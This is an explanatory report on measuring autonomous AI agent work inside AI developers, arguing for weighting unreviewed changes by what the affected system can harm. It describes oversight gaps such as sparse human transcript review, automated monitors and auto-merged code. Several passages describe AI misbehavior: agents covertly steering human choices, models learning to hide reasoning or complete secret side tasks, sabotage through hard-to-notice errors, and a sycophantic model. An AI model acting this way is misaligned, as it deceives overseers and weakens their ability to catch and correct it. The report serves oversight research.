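# Weighting AI research autonomy by the consequence of the affected systems

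## Autonomous changes in an AI developer's research workflow

Companies that build large AI models now give much of their own research and engineering to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by reading files, writing code and running commands. When these companies report how much of the work agents do, they usually give a single percentage for all of it. Weighting research autonomy by consequence is a proposal to make these figures more informative by sorting the agents' work according to what the changed system can affect.

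An agent might rewrite a notebook that charts experiment results and also edit the code that computes rewards in a training run, with nobody checking either edit. Each edit counts as one autonomous change. A mistake in the notebook usually means a bad chart, which a researcher can redraw in minutes. Rewards are the scores that determine which behaviour the training reinforces, so a mistake in the reward code can train the wrong behaviour into the model for as long as the run lasts, and the charts may look fine throughout.

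### How a developer makes a model

A large AI model is a very big collection of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it produces for a given input. Training sets these weights, starting with pre-training, in which a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next piece of text better. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, partly by having it imitate good examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, code scores each attempt, and the program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Staff test saved copies of the model during training and eventually decide whether to release it. The real sequence is much messier than two stages, according to *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

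Training runs are part of a larger cycle of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides this cycle into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI can take part in all four, though the evidence is uneven. For instance, monitoring a large training run requires rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI systems do this.

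Epoch AI divides the work much more finely, into more than sixty tasks. Its staff considered arranging them by stage of model development but decided against it, partly because a task such as writing code for experiments would appear at several stages. For the same reason, task names are a poor guide to consequence. "Writing code" describes both the notebook edit and the reward edit, so one has to look at the system the code belongs to. The six kinds below are a working division, not an industry standard.

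- Exploratory notebooks are documents that mix code, charts and notes, where a researcher tries things out. Other systems seldom depend on them.
- Training pipelines are the programs that prepare data, feed it to the model, compute rewards and update the weights.
- Model weights are the trained numbers themselves, stored as files. Anyone who can overwrite or swap those files can change the model without touching a line of code.
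- Evaluation code runs the tests that measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Staff rely on the results when they decide whether to continue with a model or release it.
- Safety tooling is software that monitors, restricts or tests AI systems, such as monitors that watch agents at work, sandboxes that confine them, and classifiers that detect misuse. It overlaps with evaluation code where the test is one for dangerous behaviour.
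- Access permissions are the rules that fix which people and which agents may read, change or run what. An edit here alters which later edits are possible.

### From an edit to a training run

The reward edit illustrates how a change moves through the workflow, though the details vary by company. Suppose a researcher notices that a model earns full marks for programs that never finish running, and asks an agent to fix the scoring.

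The agent creates a branch, which is its own copy of the shared code, and makes its edits there. The researcher could watch the session, but someone running many agents mostly won't. An automated monitor may well check the agent's actions, with no person involved in that step. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, such a monitor checks every action by agents on the main internal platform before it runs, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and in August 2026 the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000.

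Next, the company's servers run the tests, which catch crashes and any wrong values that somebody thought to test for. They cannot show that the new scoring rule rewards the right thing unless a test checks exactly that, and the agent may have written the tests along with the edit. A person gets involved at this stage only if something fails and the agent cannot fix it.

The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to add its edit to the shared code, which software teams have traditionally had a person review. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic now runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed code changes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck there as Claude produces more code. These reports show why a company would be tempted to have people read less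 of the code, though neither establishes that people have stopped reading it. The rule for that part of the codebase determines whether the reward edit also needs human approval, and whether a person merges it into the shared code or it merges automatically once the checks have passed.

The merged code has no effect until a training run loads it. The company may want a senior person to approve the launch of a large run, but that person is approving a budget and a plan and is unlikely to read every line that has changed since the previous run. A small run may need no approval if the agent can use computing power at its own discretion. The agent may also launch the run directly from its branch, in which case the edit affects a model without being reviewed or merged.

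People can also step in after an agent has acted. Anthropic has a second monitoring system that examines agents' activity afterwards. Mint reports that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 to humans. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later. The company killed the run 2.5 hours after that. Although this human response was quick by most standards, it came after the agent had acted.

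Changes to other systems take effect in fewer steps. A notebook edit takes effect as soon as the agent runs the notebook. A new access rule may apply as soon as the agent saves it, and a replaced weights file may take effect the next time a program loads it. A company that counted only merged code would miss all of these changes.

### What makes a change autonomous

An autonomous change is one an AI agent makes that takes effect without a person first approving that particular change. The reward edit is autonomous if the automated reviewer passes it and a rule merges it, even though a researcher asked for the fix and a director approved the training run. If a colleague reads and approves the edit before the run, it is not autonomous, even though the agent wrote every line. Edits the agent makes under a standing permission to edit the pipeline are still autonomous, because no one approved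 them individually. An edit is also still autonomous if an alarm brings a person in after it takes effect.

Dividing the autonomous changes by all changes, with every change counted equally, gives the unweighted autonomy share.

Human review means that a person examines a change and can reject it. A recorded approval shows only that someone clicked a button. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may define review differently, so that a quick glance at one counts the same as a detailed audit at another. They also warn that human approval can be perfunctory even where written rules require it. Their stricter notion of oversight requires the overseer to understand the research process and exercise informed control over it.

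Some evidence suggests that an AI agent can influence what people approve. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each person's agent was covertly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They do not say how often people would have chosen it unprompted, so not all of the 86% is necessarily deference. Even a moderate effect would matter for the count of autonomous changes. The count excludes any edit a person approved, even with little scrutiny, so it would understate how many changes took effect without real review.

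### The automation scale

Developers and researchers have begun to use a scale that measures how much of a task current AI systems automate, not the consequence of the affected systems. Epoch AI rated each of its tasks on this scale from 0 to 5 and called its own ratings quite subjective. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic then adopted the scale for an index of its research automation, with the steps labelled AL0 to AL5, for "automation level".

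| Level | Label | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a human mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does "large chunks under close human direction"; the human "still makes calls and stitches things together" |
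| AL4 | Leads | AI is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask"; the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic's names for the two levels that matter most at present are "AI collaborates" (AL3) and "AI leads" (AL4).

A task at AL4 may contain no autonomous changes, if the supervising person approves each edit before it takes effect, or a hundred, if that person looks only at the final result. The phrase "approves outputs" covers both cases. The share of changes that took effect without approval therefore can't be calculated from Anthropic's report that Claude leads about a quarter of its research and development.

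The scale also doesn't measure effects, since every row in the table describes who does the work. If an agent rewrites the plotting notebook from a one-line request while a person supervises loosely, the task is at AL4. Rewriting the reward code in the same way is also at AL4. An engineer who writes the reward rule by hand and asks a chatbot about syntax is working at AL1, but if her rule is wrong, it would do the same damage to the model as the same wrong rule written by an agent.

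Epoch AI designed the scale to track how close AI systems are to doing AI research on their own, so it split a task in two when AI would plausibly automate the halves at very different times. In making these splits, it did not consider how much harm a mistake in either half could do. Pistillo and colleagues point out that, as a result, the list of tasks includes deciding what to ship into the company's main model but not deciding whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents.

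### The proposal and its origins

The proposal keeps the record of who did the work and adds a record of what the work could affect. Consequence here means how much harm a wrong change could do, judged by its severity, its reach, whether anyone can reverse it and how hard the error is to notice. The proposal groups systems or actions into tiers by the consequence of a wrong change. A company could then publish a separate autonomy share for each tier, or combine the tiers into one figure that gives a change to an access rule more weight than a change to a notebook. Readers would learn whether agents work without approval mainly where mistakes would do little harm.

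Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) already treats autonomy and risk as separate questions. The study covers real-world use of Claude's agents, in settings that "vary widely in consequence", and examines both how much autonomy people grant the agents and whether the agents' actions are risky.

For AI research itself, the nearest source is the GovAI paper from March 2026, in which Chan and colleagues suggest fourteen metrics. One is a survey of how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching training runs, dividing computing power between teams and deploying models. Staff would report whether AI drafted the options, supplied the analysis or made recommendations that people adopted largely unchanged, and how they oversaw it. The reasoning is close to the idea of weighting, because a failure matters more in a more important decision. Another metric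 is a permission list, which records the actions AI agents may take and the human approval each requires. A third would record defects in AI-generated work, including their severity, the kind of review the work had received and when someone found them. Chan and colleagues would read the survey and the defect record together, since an increase in both AI involvement in high-stakes decisions and defects would raise a concern that neither increase would raise alone.

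A November 2026 report from Apollo Research plots automation level against the permissions and resources that agents hold. Pistillo and colleagues compare an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips, which can affect how efficiently models run, with an automated researcher, which could influence how the next model is trained and how the company evaluates it.

No complete weighting scheme appears to have been published. Such a scheme would list the systems, assign them to tiers, decide how to treat work that touches several tiers, and turn the result into figures that an outsider could check. Chan and colleagues set no tiers or weights and leave companies to determine which decisions are high-stakes. Pistillo and colleagues do not sort systems into tiers either, but suggest that policymakers develop a general taxonomy of consequential decisions. Anyone who wants a complete scheme today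 has to assemble it from partial proposals like these and from older safety standards in other fields.

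## Why one unweighted share of autonomous work misleads

The unweighted autonomy share takes a single division:

share = autonomous changes ÷ all changes

It is also an average of the rates in each tier. Suppose a company has two tiers, notebooks (n) and consequential systems (c) such as reward code and access rules. Let w stand for the fraction of all changes that fall in a tier, and r for the fraction of that tier's changes that are autonomous. Then

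share = (wₙ × rₙ) + (w꜀ × r꜀)

An "unweighted" share still weights each tier by its part of the total volume of work, and volume has little to do with how much harm a mistake could do. If a company makes far more notebook changes than any other kind, notebook changes will largely determine the result.

The invented company below starts in quarter A. Quarters B and C are two different ways its next quarter could turn out.

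| Quarter | Notebook changes | Of these, autonomous | Consequential changes | Of these, autonomous | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 54.6% |
| B | 40,000 | 20,000 (50%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 49.3% |
| C | 40,000 | 24,000 (60%) | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 58.6% |

In quarter B, agents made 200 unapproved changes to consequential systems, up from 10 in quarter A, but the overall share of autonomous work fell by about five points. A reader who saw only that share would probably conclude that people had taken back some control. The 200 changes barely affect the share because they are under 1% of the quarter's autonomous changes. Even if agents had made all 1,000 changes to consequential systems without approval, the share would have been 51.2%, still lower than in quarter A.

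Quarter C misleads in the other direction. The share rises by about four points, although agents have no more freedom in either tier than before. The company made more notebook changes, and notebooks have the higher rate. This is a mix effect, in which the total changes because the proportions of different work change, while the rate in each kind of work stays the same.

### Separating the mix effect from changes within tiers

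Anyone who has the counts for each tier can separate the effect of the mix from the effect of the rates by applying the old rates to the new volumes and seeing how far the share moves. Quarter C already does this for the step from A to B, because it combines A's rates with B's volumes. The mix effect is therefore the difference between A and C, a rise of 3.9 points. The difference between C and B comes from the rates. The lower notebook rate subtracts 9.8 points, and the consequential rate, which matters most for safety, adds only 0.5 points despite rising twentyfold. Together, the mix and rate effects lower the share by 5.4 points before rounding.

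The exact split depends on the order of the steps. If the analyst changes the rates first and the volumes second, the mix effect is 2.0 points and the consequential rate contributes 1.7. Both orders are valid, and some analysts average the two results. A company that published such a split would need to choose one method and keep to it. Publishing the rate in each tier avoids the problem, because those rates don't depend on the order.

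The overall share can even move in the opposite direction from the rates in both tiers, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose notebook changes grow to 40,000 again, while the notebook rate falls from 60% to 57% and the consequential rate from 1% to 0.5%. The overall share still rises, from 54.6% to 55.6%, so the published figure would show autonomy growing in a quarter when it fell in both tiers.

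The fourfold growth in notebook changes is invented, but there is good reason to expect large shifts in the mix of changes. When agents make a kind of work easier, people ask for more of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff using Claude for work that would not otherwise have happened, such as building exploratory tools and clearing up old problems. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Work like this quickly adds many changes to the total, and they may have little in common with earlier changes.

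OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides more direct evidence. OpenAI staff sorted the output of its coding agents by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues more generally that the fraction of work AI does is a poor measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

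Anthropic and OpenAI already guard against a similar problem when they report how often tasks succeed. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can shift the success rates of Claude's coding sessions in the short term, and it reports those rates separately for trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks. OpenAI splits its success rates by how long a task would take a person. Reporting a separate autonomy rate for each tier would apply the same remedy, but group tasks by consequence instead of difficulty.

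### What the published figures count

Companies publish figures that measure something other than the unweighted share of autonomous work. Anthropic's share of code written by Claude measures authorship, its figure for work that Claude "leads" measures how the work is divided, and OpenAI's agent workdays measure time. All three combine work on notebooks with work on training pipelines, so they have the same weakness as the example above, and each has other problems too.

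Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. By November the company put the figure above 90%, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If Anthropic measures by volume, as the wording suggests, a long plotting script adds more to this share than a one-line edit that gives every agent access to a training cluster.

More importantly, the share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much of its work is autonomous. Anthropic describes engineers directing and reviewing the code that Claude writes. If they approve every edit before it takes effect, Claude could write 90% of the code without making a single autonomous change. If automated checks merge everything instead, nearly all of Claude's changes could be autonomous, yet the published share would be the same.

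Pistillo and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's measurements on the automation scale, the share of research and development that Claude "leads" (AL4) rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. They also report that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured. That leaves at least 64% of the work at AL3, so a person still made the decisions in most of the work.

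A share above a threshold can also exaggerate or miss a change. If many tasks move from just below AL4 to just above it, the 26% share at AL4 or above jumps, though little may have changed in how people work. If people supervise tasks already at AL4 much less closely, that share stays the same, even if some of those tasks reach AL5.

OpenAI publishes a ratio of agent effort to human effort. In mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the total for human labour. Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 for November. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. Several agents can run at once, so the figure does not mean that one agent does three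 days' research in a day.

Running time is an especially poor guide to consequence. An agent that watches a training run overnight counts as more than a full workday of autonomous work and may change nothing, while an edit to an access rule may matter more but takes seconds. Ten agents that try the same fix in parallel add ten times the running time of one, though the company may keep only one result. Running time also doesn't measure how independently agents work. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks in its four-to-eight-hour group, measured by how long a person would take, involved at least one human intervention.

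The ratio is also hard to compare across companies. OpenAI's figures cover most but not all use of its coding agents, and they count every member of the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. eWeek describes the ratio as including subagents, which are agents that other agents launch, but OpenAI says this only about its separate figures on how many agents run at the same time. A company that left subagents out could report a much lower ratio for the same work.

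### Two misreadings

Even specialists can overinterpret such figures. In their executive summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the rise from under 1% to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over "important high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment decisions". Later in the report, they describe decision-making as the least advanced part of the handover. They write that people still set the higher-level direction and still control consequential go/no-go decisions.

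The later passage is better supported. Work at AL4 still has a human supervisor, and Pistillo and colleagues themselves interpret "leads" as plausibly meaning that people no longer make the granular decisions along the way. A company can delegate thousands of granular decisions, such as which file to edit or which setting to try next, without delegating the decision to release a model. OpenAI likewise reports that its people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of its agents' output, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because approving a training run takes very little text.

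The 26% also doesn't prove that people still make every important decision. Epoch AI's list includes a phase for deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources, and Claude may lead some of those tasks. Without a breakdown by task, nobody outside Anthropic can tell. There are early signs that agents are taking on some research decisions. Anthropic describes a safety research project in which Claude-based agents designed every experiment, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but has not said which ones.

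The same executive summary also reports that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. A reader could easily misread this to mean that 99.99% of what agents do, including their code changes, takes effect without anyone having looked at it.

The figure describes safety monitoring, in which automated monitors pass a few transcripts of agents' work to people. At Anthropic, roughly 100,000 transcripts are flagged each week, or one or two in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of these, or between 0.00005% and 0.0001%, and this covers only the company's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's reports imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding transcripts went to a person. Later in their report, Pistillo and colleagues use the more exact phrase "dedicated human safety review".

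Code review is separate from transcript review. Suppose an agent changes the reward code and a colleague reads every line before merging it. If the monitor finds nothing suspicious, nobody on the safety team opens the transcript, and the session counts as unreviewed in the 0.01% figure even though the change was not autonomous. A session can also count as reviewed when the change was autonomous, as when an agent's edit to an access rule takes effect at once and a person reads the flagged transcript the next day.

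The denominators also differ, since one transcript may contain twenty changes and another none, so the low percentage doesn't measure the share of changes that people approve. It is still a reason to ask how well the monitors work, because people see almost nothing that the monitors don't flag.

### What an average can leave out

An average can also hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. Pistillo and colleagues point out that this may happen while people still have some part in most of a company's work.

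Suppose a company has 50 lines of research with 20 tasks each, and AI leads 260 of the 1,000 tasks. AI's share is 26% however those tasks are distributed. If each line has five or six of them, people do or closely direct most of the work in every line. But if AI leads all 20 tasks in 13 lines, from choosing the experiments to interpreting the results, an early mistake in one of those lines could pass through every later step without a person examining it closely. The company would have good reason to worry if one of those lines worked on reward code.

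Sorting work by consequence would not solve this on its own, because a rate for each tier is still an average, and all the autonomous changes in a tier could come from one project. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore have companies report automation levels for each category of task and also flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. The flag is useful because it applies to a line of research across systems, regardless of how much other work the company does.

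METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on how AI's contribution varies within a company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated for 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Much of AI's contribution came from people using it as a research assistant, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

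In the words of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, METR also concluded that "AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). At about the same time, Claude was writing over 90% of the company's merged code. Both can be true, because the most important contributions to a new model may be a small part of the code, or may not be code at all. A reader who saw only the 90% figure might well have guessed that people had little left to contribute.

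However, METR was studying what speeds up progress, not what could do harm if it went wrong. A new access rule doesn't improve a model's abilities, but it could let an agent overwrite the weights. The conclusion about training therefore doesn't show that people approve the changes to Anthropic's most sensitive systems.

Outsiders also have limited ability to check the assessment. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

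### California's disengagement reports

Regulators have met a similar problem with self-driving cars. For years, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies that tested these cars on public roads with a safety driver to report their "disengagements" each year. These were the times a car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or because the driver had to take over to keep the car safe. The companies also reported how many miles their cars had driven in autonomous mode, so journalists and investors could rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

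Critics of the ranking, including Waymo and Cruise, which had filed some of the reports, objected mainly that miles vary in difficulty. Driving on an empty motorway is far easier than driving through a crowded city centre, so a company that sought out difficult streets would look worse than one that avoided them. Companies also had to judge for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. Some critics worried that the ranking would discourage drivers from taking over when they should.

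The arithmetic is the same as in quarter C. Suppose a company's cars drive 10,000 motorway miles with one disengagement and 1,000 city miles with ten, or 1,000 miles per disengagement overall. The next year they drive 40,000 motorway miles with four disengagements, and the city figures stay the same. The company now reports about 2,900 miles per disengagement overall, nearly three times as many, although its cars are no better on either kind of road.

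In April 2025 the department proposed rules that would replace these reports with reports on failures of the driving system. The rules in force may no longer require the annual count, so anyone who cites California as a model for AI reporting should check them first. The old reports are still relevant because they were detailed and compulsory, yet the figure that most people took from them was not comparable between companies. A legal duty to report a single autonomy share could easily have the same result.

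### The case for a simple share

The main advantage of a simple share is that it takes little extra work to calculate, because a company's code system already records who wrote each change. OpenAI notes that the amount of code a team produces is easy to gather but hard to interpret, while measures closer to research progress could be more useful but are complex to develop and validate. Chan and colleagues also sort their metrics by effort, and the oversight metric that requires the most is looking back at which defects escaped review.

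A simple share also leaves less to argue about. Nobody has to decide whether evaluation code is more consequential than safety tooling, and a company can't improve its figure by moving an awkward system into a lower tier. Both problems are a serious objection to any weighted scheme, because someone has to choose the weights, and the company being measured knows its systems best.

The simple share can still be manipulated, though, because someone has to decide what counts as one change. If researchers in quarter A saved their notebook edits in pieces half the size, there would be 20,000 notebook changes instead of 10,000, and the share would rise from 54.6% to 57.2% even though the work and the approvals were the same.

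The best defence of a simple share is that a large change in it is hard to explain away. Anthropic concedes that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that its eightfold increase in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but it argues that the increase still indicates an acceleration. The argument is even stronger for the share of code that Claude writes, which rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026. Because an average can't be higher than the highest rate that goes into it, a change in the mix of code could have produced that rise alone only if Claude had already been writing over 80% of some kind of code in early 2025, and that kind had then grown to dominate the codebase. This is very unlikely, as engineers at the time were mostly copying and pasting Claude's suggestions. The rise is therefore good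 evidence that Claude's role in writing code expanded.

The unweighted code share will be less useful from here on. A share above 90% has under ten points left to rise, so it has almost no room to reflect which systems agents are later allowed to change without approval. Pistillo and colleagues expect the existing measures of how much work agents do to reach their limits soon, if they haven't already. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together because each has different weaknesses. A company could do this and keep its simple share by publishing the number of changes and the number of autonomous changes in each tier, which readers could add up to get the overall figure.

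## What an unreviewed change can do in each kind of system

A company that wants to publish separate counts for each tier must first decide which systems are more consequential. To do that, it can ask what would happen if an agent made an ordinary mistake in each kind of system and nobody caught it before it took effect.

### Four tests of consequence

The four parts of consequence can serve as tests for comparing the answers. They are a working combination, not a published standard.

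- Severity is how bad the harm is where it occurs. A wrong chart may waste an afternoon, while a model that encourages a user's dangerous impulse could get someone hurt.
- Reach is how many later runs, models or users inherit the change.
- Reversibility is how far the company can undo the change and its effects, and at what cost. Restoring old code takes minutes, but it doesn't alter a model that has already trained on the wrong code.
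- Detection is how hard the error is to notice. The worst case is a change that weakens the company's means of noticing errors in general.

Earlier work uses parts of this list. Pistillo and colleagues call a decision consequential if getting it wrong would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that automation could compromise the AI supply chain in ways that are "hard to notice and costly to revert".

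The tests interact, because an error usually keeps doing harm until someone stops it. As a rough guide,

total harm = harm per affected case × cases per day × days until someone stops it + cost of repair

The damage an unreviewed change can do depends on how severe the error is, how many people it affects, how long it goes unnoticed and how easily its effects can be reversed. A mild error can therefore do a lot of damage if it affects many people or goes unnoticed for months.

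### Consequence and risk

Consequence covers only the harm a wrong change could do, while risk also depends on how often changes are wrong and how often someone catches the wrong ones in time.

Suppose agents make 10,000 notebook changes in a quarter, 5% of them are wrong and get past every check, and each error wastes an hour of work. The expected loss is 500 hours. Suppose they also make 100 changes to reward code, where only 0.5% are wrong and get past every check, but each error leads to 2,000 hours of tracing and retraining. The expected loss is 1,000 hours. In this invented example, reward errors are a thousand times rarer but account for twice the loss. If a better model made half as many mistakes everywhere, both losses would halve, but each wrong reward edit would still lead to 2,000 hours of work.

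Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the dangers of its model Claude Mythos Preview, similarly separates how large a possible harm is from how likely it is. Anthropic judged this model the best-aligned it had released, meaning the most reliable at pursuing the goals its developers intend. It still rated the overall risk, though very low, as higher than for previous models, and noted that the new model was more capable and worked more autonomously. Risk can rise this way even if the company's systems are no more consequential than before.

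A system's tier should depend only on how much harm a bad change could do, not on how likely a bad change is. If likelihood counted too, a company could move its reward code to a lower tier with every new model by arguing that the new agents make fewer mistakes. Readers would then have to trust the company's opinion of its own agents, but the autonomy share is reported separately for each tier to show how much depends on those agents being right.

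Consequence also doesn't depend on motive. A wrong line of reward code trains the same wrong behaviour whether it was a mistake or sabotage. Anthropic's assessment leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people because it concerns harmful actions by the AI itself. The examples below are all ordinary mistakes, but a saboteur could do more damage by choosing an error that nobody is likely to notice.

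### Exploratory notebooks

Suppose an agent tidies a notebook that compares two training methods, and its new code excludes crashed runs from the average scores. One method crashes far more often than the other, so the exclusion makes it look better than it is.

The chart is wrong as soon as the agent reruns the notebook. The researcher may notice that it covers 14 runs when she launched 20, or she may find out only when she tries to repeat the result. Restoring the old line and redrawing the chart takes a few minutes, but she loses any work she has built on the wrong answer.

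In a typical notebook, an error does little harm and reaches one researcher and perhaps a few colleagues. They can undo nearly all of the harm, and the error doesn't make any other error harder to notice. Some notebooks are much more consequential.

### Training pipelines

Two documented cases show how far a mistake in training can spread. Users noticed one within days, while the other affected at least three models before Anthropic disclosed it.

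In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

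As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the users' signal scores the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.10 points higher overall (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.3). If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.05 points higher. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody asked for it and each signal works as before, so somebody who read only the edit that added the users' signal could easily have approved it.

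The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them will have used the updated model in those few days.

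In OpenAI's account, which mentions no AI agent, people made the decisions. The case is therefore evidence of what a wrong reward change can do, not of how often agents make one. It also shows that human review doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

The other, less visible case involves the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. People or automated monitors can read it for signs of bad intent. Developers who want to rely on this reasoning try to keep the reward code from scoring it. If the code penalizes reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

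In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to this reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task) for Mythos Preview. The error occurred only in tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its disclosure, Anthropic did not attribute the error to an agent.

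Nobody knows how much damage the error did. Anthropic thinks it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. In a test where a model has to complete a secret side task without giving itself away, the success rate on transcripts with long reasoning rose from roughly 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. The increase may have other causes, since Mythos Preview is also much more capable.

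The error could also reach later models. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that a new model could learn obscured reasoning from them. There is no direct evidence that this has happened. Correcting the reward code only prevents further exposure. To remove any effect on a finished model, a company would probably have to repeat the affected training, and it might not know which later models to check.

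Redwood Research also suggests, in what it labels speculation, that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught the error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random episodes include at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The auditor must still recognise the problem. An earlier, separate error in the training of Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same audit would have had at most about a 1% chance of including one of them.

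Anthropic did not believe the errors it had found in its processes posed significant safety risks for a model at this level, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Redwood Research acknowledges that Anthropic relied little on reading its models' reasoning when arguing that they were safe. The same mistake would matter more at a company that relied heavily on that reasoning.

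Agents could multiply this kind of error. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an employee at a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments. Each environment sets tasks and scores the attempts, so one repeated mistake could enter hundreds of scoring rules. Anthropic evaluates environments before training and has found and fixed many problems this way. However, it hasn't measured how well this works, and it knows that some faulty environments got through.

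A mistake in a training pipeline can therefore be severe, and it can reach every user of a model and perhaps its successors. A company can restore an earlier model if it has a good one, but it can't reverse what users did on bad advice. The ease of detecting a mistake varies most. The public noticed a change in tone within days, but a change in how openly a model reasons may never be noticed.

### Model weights

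The examples for weights, safety tooling and permissions are invented, because public accounts of ordinary mistakes in these systems are scarce.

Suppose someone asks an agent to free up storage. The agent deletes old copies of a model and updates the label that sets which copy the company's internal assistant loads. By mistake, it puts the label on a copy without the final safety training. Because no code changed, there is nothing for a code reviewer to check, and the servers load that copy when they next restart.

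A company may well have copies of a model that lack safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes tests of multiple "helpful-only" copies, which had no safeguards or other harmlessness training, alongside copies that had been through broad safety training. Helpful-only copies are worth keeping because refusals can hide what a model is capable of, but it is dangerous to confuse them with the finished model.

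If the servers compare the file with a record of the approved copy before they load it, they will catch the mistake at once. Otherwise, employees may notice only when the assistant answers a request it should refuse. The company can then move the label back to the correct copy in minutes, unless the agent has deleted that copy. If it has, and there is no backup, the company must repeat part of the training.

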